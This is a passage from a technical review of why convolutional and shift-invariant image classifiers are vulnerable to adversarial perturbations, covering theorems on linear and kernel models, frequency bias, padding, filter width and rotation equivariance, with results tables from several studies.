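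Singla and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional network on the two images. They measured robustness with DDN, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image, in ℓ2 distance, that alters the network's prediction. The distance it found was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

Their first theorem extends the linear argument to any two sets of images. Average the score w·x over all d shifts of an image x. Every weight meets every pixel exactly once, so the average is

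(w₁ + … + w_d)(x₁ + … + x_d)/d,

which depends on the image only through its total brightness. If all shifts of one class score above a threshold and all shifts of the other score below it, the averages must do so too. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if every image in one is brighter, on average, than every image in the other. The widest possible gap between the classes is √d times the smallest difference in average brightness.

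The dots are an extreme case because their average brightness differs by only 2/d. Two 28 × 28 images whose averages differ by 0.1 would have a gap of 2.8, wider than the gap of 2 between the dots when their position is fixed. Images of a horizontal and a vertical line of the same length and colour have the same average brightness, so there is no gap between them and no shift-invariant linear classifier can tell them apart.

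The example makes the fully connected solution look better than it is, because some of that solution's robustness comes from solving an easier problem. Its weights, (1, 0, 0, …, 0), give a white dot in any position but the first a score of exactly zero, so it cannot classify images that the shift-invariant classifier labels correctly.

A shift-invariant classifier can also be robust on the dots. One such rule compares how far the brightest pixel is above grey with how far the darkest pixel is below it, and chooses the class with the larger difference. It works for dots in any position. For an image with a white dot, the smallest change that reaches the rule's boundary dims the dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.71 at every image size. A convolutional network can compute the rule with two 1 × 1 filters and a maximum over all positions. The distance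 of 1/√d therefore comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary, which in this case amounts to averaging the pixels.

The example also shows why the small gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with average pooling do not guarantee robustness. A classifier that outputs the average pixel value has a gradient √d times shorter than the fixed-position classifier's, but its score for the white dot is d times smaller, so the boundary is √d times closer.

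### Why very wide networks learn the same boundary

Networks can learn curved boundaries, so the linear result does not automatically apply to them. The second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no constant terms and normally distributed initial weights, in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, training with squared error gives the same result as kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from the similarity k between a new image and each training image. The architecture determines the formula for k. The theorem applies to the smoothest kernel regression function that fits the training labels exactly, meaning the one with the smallest norm associated with k.

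The two dots are one example of a training set with an image x labeled +1 and its negative −x labeled −1. By symmetry, the output for a new image z is proportional to the difference between its similarities to the two training images, k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For the fully connected network, the nonlinear parts cancel and leave 2z·x. The predicted label is therefore the sign of z·x, and the boundary lies at a distance of ‖x‖ from each training image.

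The convolutional network compares small patches instead of whole images. Its similarity is the average of the same formula over every pairing of a patch from z with a patch from x. The nonlinear parts cancel again, and because the patches wrap around the edges, every pixel of z meets every pixel of x equally often. The difference is therefore proportional to

(z₁ + … + z_d)(x₁ + … + x_d).

The network classifies z only by whether it is brighter or darker than grey on average. Filter size changes the constant multiplying this product but not the decision boundary.

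These formulas also show how much invariance reduces the distance to the boundary for images other than dots. The distance in the convolutional network, divided by the distance in the fully connected one, equals the absolute value of the pixels' average divided by their root mean square. For a dot, the ratio is 1/√d. For an image with an average of 0.3 and a root mean square of 0.6, the distance is halved, and for a uniformly light image it is unchanged. If the average is exactly zero, this kind of convolutional network cannot distinguish x from −x, and the theorem excludes that case.

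The proof covers a training set of only two opposite images and does not extend to larger sets. It does explain the dot experiment, where networks of ordinary width came close to the predicted distances without meeting the theorem's conditions.

### From a fully connected network to an invariant one

Singla and colleagues then compared the designs on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers of 256 to 2,048 units. The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer, global average pooling and a final linear layer. They used circular padding, which extends each edge of the image with pixels from the opposite edge, so they were fully shift invariant even before training.

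The researchers measured shift invariance with a consistency score, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random shift. The convolutional networks scored 100% by design, while eight fully connected networks scored between 16.0% and 20.7%. The researchers trained all the models for 20 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rates. The fully connected networks kept more of their clean accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks, especially with large perturbation budgets. Clean accuracy was similar for both designs, so ranking them by robust accuracy or by the drop from clean accuracy gives the same result.

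These networks still differed in their number of layers and weights. A further experiment on MNIST removed that difference by giving every network one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the digit image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding allows more positions. With a total padding of 27 pixels in each direction, each filter is applied at all 28 × 28 shifts, and the average over those positions no longer depends on where the digit is.

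| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust under both kinds of attack. This is the paper's best evidence about trained networks, because the number of weights stays the same while the architecture moves from fully connected to convolutional. But padding also increases the number of positions the network averages over, so the experiment does not separate the effect of shift invariance from that of averaging. Repeating the experiment with a maximum instead of an average would help, since the dot example suggests that networks using a maximum can behave very differently from those using an average.

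The choice of data also favours the fully connected design. MNIST digits are centred, so recognising a digit in the corner helps little on the test set, yet the shift-invariant network has to treat all positions alike.

The attack is a weakness in all these comparisons. PGD took ten steps from a single random starting point, and the experiments included no gradient-free attack. If the fully connected networks had larger class scores, gradient masking could explain part of their advantage. A stronger attack could equally well widen the gap.

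### Larger networks

Large convolutional networks are rarely exactly shift invariant. A network that halves the resolution five times is generally invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, even with circular padding. Most networks pad with zeros, which breaks even this invariance, though they are usually still approximately invariant after training. AlexNet is much less invariant than later designs because it has fully connected layers where they have global pooling.

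Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with ResNets on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ResNets classified unperturbed images much more accurately but did worse under attack, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. The two accuracy curves therefore cross, which is stronger evidence than if the fully connected networks had only lost less accuracy from a lower starting point.

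They compared consistency with robustness across several architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Sparse-MLP in the table is a three-layer fully connected network trained with a method that encourages sparse weights. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. The BiT models are ResNets pretrained, like the transformers here, on a larger version of ImageNet.

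| Data | Less shift-invariant networks | Consistency | More shift-invariant networks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse-MLP | 29.2% | ResNets | above 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 34.8% | ResNets | above 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 78.1% | Other convolutional networks | above 85% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 78.1% | BiT-ResNet50 | 87.2% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 83.5% | BiT-ResNet101 | 88.3% |

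In each row, Singla and colleagues rate the less invariant network as more robust. On CIFAR-10, however, AlexNet and Sparse-MLP had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets. Singla and colleagues argue that these two networks lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbation budget grew, but they could still be less accurate than the ResNets at a given budget.

The ImageNet comparisons involve too many differences to isolate the effect of shift invariance. AlexNet has fewer layers than its successors, and transformers process images very differently. Singla and colleagues addressed one alternative explanation, that the fragility comes from batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training. AlexNet was also more robust than versions of VGG, another convolutional design, without batch normalisation. This weakens the alternative explanation but leaves depth, filter size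 and clean accuracy as possible causes. The consistency scores of the smaller-patch transformer and BiT-ResNet50 also differ by less than four points, which is a small gap to explain a large difference in robustness.

A later experiment changed far fewer things at once. In *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained the same 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with each of four kinds of padding. With 3 × 3 filters and standard training, clean accuracy was 90.3% with zero padding and 90.1% with circular padding. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 8.5% with zero padding and 4.7% with circular padding. Circular padding had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the four kinds at every filter size they tried, with and without adversarial training.

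Gavrikov and Keuper's result shows that padding affects robustness, but not that shift invariance is the reason, because they did not measure consistency. The result seems to support the case against shift invariance, since exact invariance to circular shifts requires circular padding. However, they cite earlier work which found that zero padding increases translation invariance and that circular padding appears to break it. The two claims may rely on different meanings of "shift", since content that leaves an ordinary photograph on the left does not reappear on the right, as it would in a circular shift.

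### Data on which the invariant network wins

Making a network shift invariant resembles training a fully connected network on every shifted copy of every image. More training data usually helps, so it is not obvious why these copies should lower robustness. Singla and colleagues examined this with two artificial datasets in which each input has 2,000 values. Each class contains n orthogonal vectors (the dot product of any two is zero).

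In the first dataset, the vectors point in random directions. In the second, they are sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, so larger numbers mean greater robustness.

| Data | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
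| Random vectors | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With 50 random vectors per class, the fully connected network is more than three times as robust as the convolutional one. With waves, the convolutional network is about twice as robust, and the difference is larger at n = 200.

The reversal occurs because shifting a wave preserves its frequency. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of that frequency, so all shifted copies of the odd-frequency class lie in a space orthogonal to all shifted copies of the even-frequency class. A rule that compares the strength of the odd and even frequencies would place its boundary at a distance of 0.71 from every wave of length 1. The convolutional network's boundary is much closer than that, although shift invariance allows the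 larger distance.

Random vectors behave differently, because the shifts of even one of them spread through all 2,000 dimensions. With n = 50, the convolutional network has to give all 100,000 shifted vectors in each class the same label. The two sets occupy the same space, so no simple rule separates them by a wide margin. The fully connected network only has to separate the original 100 vectors.

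Singla and colleagues tentatively attribute the loss of robustness to a smaller margin, the gap between the classes on either side of the boundary. They argue that shifts, which often increase the number of dimensions the data occupy, lower robustness only if they also reduce the margin. To separate the two effects, they made a third dataset by adding to every vector a component of length p in a direction shared by its class. Adding more vectors then increases the number of dimensions, but the shared component keeps the gap between the classes at √2·p or more.

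The only network tested on this dataset was fully connected. Without a common component, the average distance fell from 0.106 with 50 vectors per class to 0.060 with 200. With p = 0.3, the same increase in vectors lowered it only from 0.181 to 0.170.

A short calculation supports their reading. For vectors of this kind, the best linear boundary lies at a distance of

√(p²/2 + 1/(2n))

from each one. With p = 0, this gives 0.100 for n = 50 and 0.050 for n = 200, close to the measured 0.106 and 0.060. With p = 0.3, it gives 0.235 and 0.218, somewhat above the measured values but with the same small change between them.

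However, the linear margin cannot explain the convolutional result on waves. Sines and cosines average to zero, so by the first theorem no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate them. The convolutional network must have used a nonlinear rule, and the robustness possible with such a rule depends on how far apart the classes are once each includes every shift of its images. Shift invariance lowers robustness when it brings the classes closer together, but it can help when they differ in something that shifts do not affect, such as frequency.

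### Rotation

Researchers can use rotation to test whether other kinds of invariance also lower robustness. Convolution by itself is equivariant to shifts, meaning that the feature maps move with the input. Group-equivariant convolutional networks extend this to rotation by applying each filter in several orientations, for example at every quarter turn.

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained ordinary and group-equivariant convolutional networks on images randomly rotated over progressively larger ranges of angles. As the range widened, the networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD attacks. On MNIST, robustness fell by more than 50% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 when training included rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. A network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees kept its accuracy above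 80% at budgets of up to 0.3. This accuracy is surprisingly high without adversarial training, and may reflect a weak attack or the way the images were scaled.

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees also makes it look like a 9, so a network trained on all rotations must place a decision boundary between almost identical images, whatever its architecture. This would reduce robustness on MNIST for a reason unrelated to invariance itself.

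*Can we have it all?*, by Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, found the same pattern on photographs, and for shifts as well as rotations. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network. The PGD budget is 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy on images rotated by a random angle.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
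| Standard | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| Standard, with all rotations | 85.0% | 0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, with all rotations | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |

At this budget, the two networks with standard training are too fragile to compare. At 2/255, the network trained on all rotations again lost more than 50% of its robustness. Under adversarial training, adding rotations lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by more than 25. The network trained with rotations kept 60% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for the network trained without them. A network of fixed size that has to learn every rotation may classify both clean and attacked images less well. Gradually increasing the range of rotations and the attack budget during training recovered some of the loss, and one version reached 66.6% clean and 37.2% robust accuracy.

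Both papers include a theorem about an artificial dataset in which each input has one strong value, which indicates the class correctly with probability p, and many weak values. In the 2020 version, the transformation swaps pairs of weak values half of the time, which removes all their information about the class. No classifier can then be right on transformed inputs with probability above p, so the theorem does not establish a trade-off with robustness. The second paper fixes this by using a pattern of weak values that remains recognisable after a shift. If p is 0.6, a classifier that is right on 90% of randomly shifted inputs can be right on at most 40% under attack, while one that uses only the strong value is right on 60% in both cases.

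Kamath and colleagues varied the training data much more than the architecture. Ordinary and group-equivariant networks had very similar robustness curves, so the results are better evidence about learning invariance from rotated images than about building it into the architecture.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared ordinary networks with networks that had built-in rotation equivariance and the same number of weights, and reached a more favourable conclusion. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled an ordinary ResNet in 77.9% of attempts and its equivariant counterpart in 52.1%. Combined rotations and shifts fooled them in 88.4% and 70.1% of attempts, respectively. The benefit depended on the design. On MNIST, combined attacks fooled one type of rotation-equivariant network in 20.5% of attempts,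 compared with 6.2% for the ordinary network.

The conflict with Kamath and colleagues is mostly about what counts as an attack. When Dumont and colleagues used FGSM and DeepFool, two gradient attacks that change pixels, both equivariant and ordinary networks failed almost completely. Equivariance added no significant protection against these attacks. The test also could not have detected any harm from equivariance, because the ordinary networks had almost no accuracy left to lose.

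Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim that equivariance does protect against changes to pixels. They added rotation- and scale-equivariant filters alongside the ordinary ones in a network's first layer and, without adversarial training, found higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A ten-layer network with only equivariant convolutions kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Gradient masking could also produce such high accuracy after standard training, so the result needs confirmation with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack.

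Wang and colleagues prove that an equivariant network has gradients of equal length at an image and at its rotated copies. This does not settle whether the network is robust, because those gradients could all be large, and an attacker who changes pixels is not restricted to rotating the image.

The experiments are also inconsistent. The network had little robustness when the rotation-equivariant layer was placed before the ordinary layers instead of beside them. The network with both rotation and scale filters did best on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but not on CIFAR-10C, a version with blur, noise and other corruptions. Under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01, it classified 3.0% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for the one with rotation filters alone.

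## How small filters and frequency preferences shape the weakness

Shift invariance limits the functions that a convolutional network can compute, but convolution can affect robustness even without such a limit. Many settings of the weights fit the same training images perfectly, and the architecture influences which one results from gradient descent, the standard training method. Researchers call this implicit bias. In convolutional networks, it is easiest to describe in terms of frequency.

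### An image as a sum of waves

Every row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies. With 0 as mid-grey, the four-value signal (3, −1, 2, 0) consists of a constant and two waves:

```
constant         1      1      1      1
slow wave        0.5   -0.5   -0.5    0.5
fastest wave     1.5   -1.5    1.5   -1.5
sum              3     -1      2      0
```

The Fourier transform gives each frequency a coefficient that describes how strong the wave is and where its peaks lie. In this signal, the constant has a coefficient of size 2, the fastest wave has one of size 3, and the slow wave has two of size 0.71 each. The squares of these sizes add up to 14, as do the squares of the four pixel values, because the transform preserves ℓ2 length. In a photograph, low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine texture and sharp edges.

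### The same classifiers, but different results from training

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared two kinds of network with no nonlinear functions between the layers. One was fully connected, and the other had convolutional layers with filters as wide as the whole input, followed by a fully connected last layer. Both can represent exactly the linear classifiers w·x, so neither is more expressive.

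If one linear classifier can separate the two classes, infinitely many can. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads the fully connected network to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, whatever the network's depth. Gradient descent instead leads the network with one convolutional layer to weights that are sparse in frequency. Among all w that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class, it selects the one whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest total magnitude.

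The difference comes from how the layers combine. In both networks, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights over all layers. Convolution multiplies the coefficients of the two layers at each frequency, so a combined coefficient of size c is the product of two factors. The sum of their squares is smallest when both are √c, which gives c + c = 2c. In a model that trains the combined weights w directly, the same coefficient adds c² to the sum, so spreading the weight thinly over many frequencies keeps the sum small. In the convolutional network, the amount added is proportional to c, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the sum, and the network relies on the frequencies that separate the classes most efficiently.

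With more convolutional layers, spreading becomes a disadvantage. In a network with three layers in total, splitting one coefficient into two halves raises the penalty by 26%. For these deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only that training ends at a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the best solution.

Suppose the training set contains the signal x = (3, −1, 2, 0) in one class and −x in the other. The fully connected network ends up with weights proportional to (3, −1, 2, 0). The network with one convolutional layer keeps only the strongest wave, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1). It would have kept the constant component if that had been the strongest, so the theorem does not imply a general preference for high frequencies.

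The proofs assume that the training loss reaches zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. They also require circular padding and a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues expected nonlinear networks with many filters to have a related but not identical preference for sparsity in frequency.

### An attack that convolution resists

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that, for linear classifiers, every limit on the perturbation has a matching measure of the weights, and the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest weights by that measure. An ℓ∞ limit matches the sum of the absolute weights, and an ℓ2 limit matches their ℓ2 length. A limit on the perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient matches the total size of the weights' Fourier coefficients, which is what the network with one convolutional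 layer minimises.

Standard training therefore makes this network as robust as a linear classifier can be on its training examples, if the attacker can perturb every frequency but each only up to a fixed strength. The table gives the smallest perturbation that brings the score of x in the example to zero.

| Measure of the perturbation | Fully connected, weights (3, −1, 2, 0) | Convolutional, weights (1, −1, 1, −1) |
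|---|---|---|
| Largest Fourier coefficient | 2.18 | 3 |
| ℓ2 norm | 3.74 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 2.33 | 1.5 |

The convolutional network's advantage disappears under the usual perturbation budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, the fully connected network has the largest margin possible for a linear classifier, so the convolutional network can at best match it.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all d values by ε and put the whole change into one wave, such as (ε, −ε, ε, −ε), whose Fourier coefficient has size ε√d. A classifier that withstands coefficients up to size R is therefore guaranteed to withstand an ℓ∞ budget only up to R/√d. In the example, this is 3/√4 = 1.5, exactly where the convolutional network fails. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, √d is 32. Neither network minimises the sum of its absolute weights, so either can be the more robust of the two in the ℓ∞ norm. When the training set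 is (1, 0.5, −1, 0.5) and its negative, the convolutional network withstands a change of 1 and the fully connected network a change of 0.83.

Faghri and colleagues found that, on artificial, linearly separable data, the linear convolutional network slowly approached the greatest possible robustness to their Fourier attack. The guarantee of this robustness does not extend to deep nonlinear networks. When they attacked leading CIFAR-10 defences with a Fourier budget of 20/255, accuracy fell almost to zero.

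### Small filters and fine detail

Practical networks use filters much narrower than the image, a case that Gunasekar and colleagues left open. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) examines this case using four designs trained on CIFAR-10: fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width filters, convolutional networks with small filters, and locally connected networks, which also have small filters but use different weights at each position. Each design had one or three hidden layers. The researchers then attacked the networks and computed the Fourier transform of every perturbation.

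The perturbations for full-width networks used fewer frequencies than those for fully connected networks, as the theory for linear networks suggests. Among linear networks with three hidden layers, the total size of the Fourier coefficients averaged 265 for full-width ones and 504 for fully connected ones. The average was 550 with small filters, so the sparsity had disappeared. More of the perturbation's energy was also in the high frequencies, and this shift was stronger in deeper networks.

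Locally connected networks showed much less of the effect, which means small filters produce it only in combination with shared weights. The results were the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The designs did not differ on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail.

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the shift with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a pattern confined to a few positions cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. A filter with a single non-zero value responds equally to all frequencies. Even the smoothing filter (¼, ½, ¼) only halves the strength of a wave that repeats every four pixels, whereas a filter as wide as the image can respond to one frequency and block all others. A network with small filters therefore cannot easily separate coarse structure from fine detail, and it learns to use the detail if that helps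 to classify the images.

They also state this as a theorem about linear networks, but the proof is weak, so the measurements are better evidence. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum spread for a small filter's frequencies, but it doesn't determine how much high-frequency energy a trained filter has. The step from one layer to many also fails in general. Applying the smoothing filter twice leaves only a quarter of the four-pixel wave, so depth can suppress high frequencies as well as amplify them.

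One experiment tested which signals each design can learn. The researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image, different for each class and limited to low, middle or high frequencies. The high-frequency pattern was a thousandth as strong as the low-frequency one. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers, which reached roughly 40% without the pattern.

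| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All four designs learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the convolutional network with small filters learned to use the other two fully. The hidden pattern is a useful but fragile feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment confirms that a fully connected network can fail to learn such a feature even when a convolutional one learns it.

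PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on 100% of images for all four designs, so this test cannot rank their robustness. The paper reports no success rates at smaller budgets and therefore does not show that the fully connected network is more robust overall.

### One wave for every image

Circular convolution preserves a wave's frequency. From this, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) concluded in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a single wave is the input change that grows most in a stack of linear convolutional layers without strides. They tested whether this holds for real networks by adding the same wave to every image. The attacker finds the most damaging frequency by trial and needs to see only the predicted labels.

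On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, one wave changed the predictions of four convolutional networks on 51% to 82% of images, while random noise within the same budget changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, a single wave used for all four architectures changed 35% to 50% of predictions, compared with 8% to 12% for noise. On MNIST, the wave barely affected three of the four networks, even at 30/255.

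A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units mostly had no such sensitive frequencies, which is an advantage against a weak attacker. But an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image has far more freedom, and such attacks fooled the fully connected networks of Szegedy and colleagues on every image.

ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. FGSM perturbations concentrated at the frequencies where single waves were most damaging, which varied with the dataset and the architecture. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore rejected the common belief that adversarial perturbations are necessarily high-frequency.

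### Wider filters and image borders

If small filters make a network depend on fragile detail, wider filters should make it more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper varied the filter width in their 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with zero padding and standard training. Their small perturbation budgets were 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Filter width in pixels | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
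|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.3% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack, small budget | 8.5% | 17.7% | 29.1% | 39.2% |

Accuracy under attack more than quadrupled, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. But at larger perturbation budgets, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, every version did worse than random guessing. After adversarial training, filter width made almost no difference to accuracy under AutoAttack.

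The result fits the explanation based on uncertainty but does not confirm it, because the study did not measure the frequencies of the perturbations. A 9 × 9 filter also has nine times as many weights as a 3 × 3 filter and needs wider padding, and either difference could affect the result. Gavrikov and Keuper think the filters matter more than the padding, but they note that an earlier study of residual networks by Huang and colleagues found no benefit from larger filters.

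Padding makes the filters at the border of a convolutional network's input overlap added pixels, which doesn't happen in a fully connected network. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged the size of successful perturbations at each position in the image. Gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ budget made unusually large changes at or next to the outermost pixels. Square Attack made unusually small changes there, and ℓ2 perturbations were mostly in the centre of the image. Most of the border effects under ℓ∞ attacks disappeared after adversarial training.

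Removing padding made the networks worse, which suggests that padding is not an important cause of the weakness. Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.2%, and accuracy under an ℓ∞ gradient attack with the small budget fell from 15.2% to 9.8%. This could be partly because feature maps shrink at every layer without padding. When the researchers enlarged the images to 48 × 48 pixels to compensate, clean accuracy recovered to 89.7%, but accuracy under attack dropped to 0.2%. They considered this drop too large to result only from the greater number of pixels open to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that networks trained on enlarged images were easier to fool, so image size probably accounts for some of the drop.

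### Whether frequency preference is a cause or a symptom

Several studies agree with Tsuzuku and Sato that the data matter as much as the network. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found large differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and models trained on ImageNet images, and concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while models for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, are much more vulnerable to low frequencies. These findings are compatible with those of Ortega Caro and colleagues, who compared architectures on the same data and saw no difference on MNIST.

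More recent work confirms that architecture has an effect when the data stay the same. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, removed all frequencies above a cut-off, and raised the cut-off step by step. Convolutional networks performed almost identically on perturbed and clean images when only low frequencies remained. Their accuracy on perturbed images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues also found lower-frequency perturbations for transformers than for a ResNet. In both studies, PGD at 8/255 fooled both kinds of network almost completely.

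Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out high frequencies can protect convolutional networks. But their attacks did not account for the filter, and an attacker who knows about it can search the remaining frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) had already stated that removing high frequencies does not make a model robust. In an example from Faghri and colleagues, an attack using only low frequencies could still fool a standard CIFAR-10 model, though it needed a Fourier budget of 50/255 instead of 8/255.

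Filter size alone does not determine a network's frequency preference. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, found that weight decay reduced the high-frequency energy in the 3 × 3 filters of a ResNet-18 to less than a third. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a training method that gives a convolutional network smoother first-layer filters. The network resisted high-frequency noise better than an ordinary one, but its advantage under PGD held only for budgets up to 1/255.

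Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect most directly, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with convolutional networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex, which makes the networks somewhat more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of the perturbation's energy in a middle band of frequencies. Robustness was also higher in networks whose perturbations had more energy at the lowest frequencies.

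They then tried to produce the same robustness by changing the frequency preference alone. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure outside a chosen band, so that only that band remained informative. Shifting networks' preference towards the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes lowered it. Shifting it towards low frequencies helped only modestly, even though the shift was much larger than the one the brain recordings had produced. Changing the frequencies a network relies on therefore does little to stop an attack, although those frequencies do indicate where one will succeed.

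## Comparisons of networks trained in the ordinary way

At the usual perturbation budgets, comparisons of standardly trained networks mostly show little difference between architectures, because all of them lose nearly all their accuracy, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Differences appear at smaller budgets, often below a single 8-bit step. Researchers have measured them for fully connected networks, transformers and several other designs, but few of their experiments change only the architecture.

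### Similar curves for very different networks

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows from zero. They define adversarial error as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. For small budgets, they found that it follows a power law,

adversarial error ≈ A · εᴮ,

where ε is in 8-bit steps and A and B are constants fitted to each model. The exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its ℓ2 version and PGD. Doubling the budget therefore roughly doubles the error.

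The MNIST experiments used a large number of randomly chosen networks, including fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers of 30 to 2,000 units and small convolutional networks. Representative linear, fully connected and convolutional models had exponents between 0.9 and 1.2. The exponent was 0.99 for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for large ImageNet models at perturbation budgets below 0.2 steps. Even a fully connected network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels had an exponent of 1.2 on its training images.

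Their explanation starts with the gap between an image's two highest class scores. Under a small perturbation, the scores change almost linearly, so an attack closes the gap at a steady rate, and the label changes when the gap reaches zero. Suppose that 1,000 images have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the attack closes each gap by 5 per unit of budget. A budget of 0.1 then changes the labels of the 50 images with gaps below 0.5, and a budget of 0.2 changes 100 labels. If the gaps close twice as fast in another network, its error is twice as large at every small budget, but its exponent is still 1.

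The exponent is therefore of little use for judging which architecture is more robust. Almost any classifier will have an exponent near 1 if some images lie very close to its boundary and about as many lie slightly further away. The models differ in the constant A. At a budget of 0.2 steps, the ImageNet models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy, so some were up to two and a half times as sensitive as others. The choice of attack changed the exponent more than the choice of model did. The exponent rose to between 1.8 and 2.5 for a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

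Cubuk and colleagues also tried to widen the gaps by penalising uncertain predictions during training. This raised accuracy under attacks that used the network's own gradients, but did not significantly help against black-box attacks, which don't use them. That pattern suggests gradient masking. In a separate search over 9,360 architectures with adversarial training, robustness correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights.

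### Fully connected networks against convolutional ones

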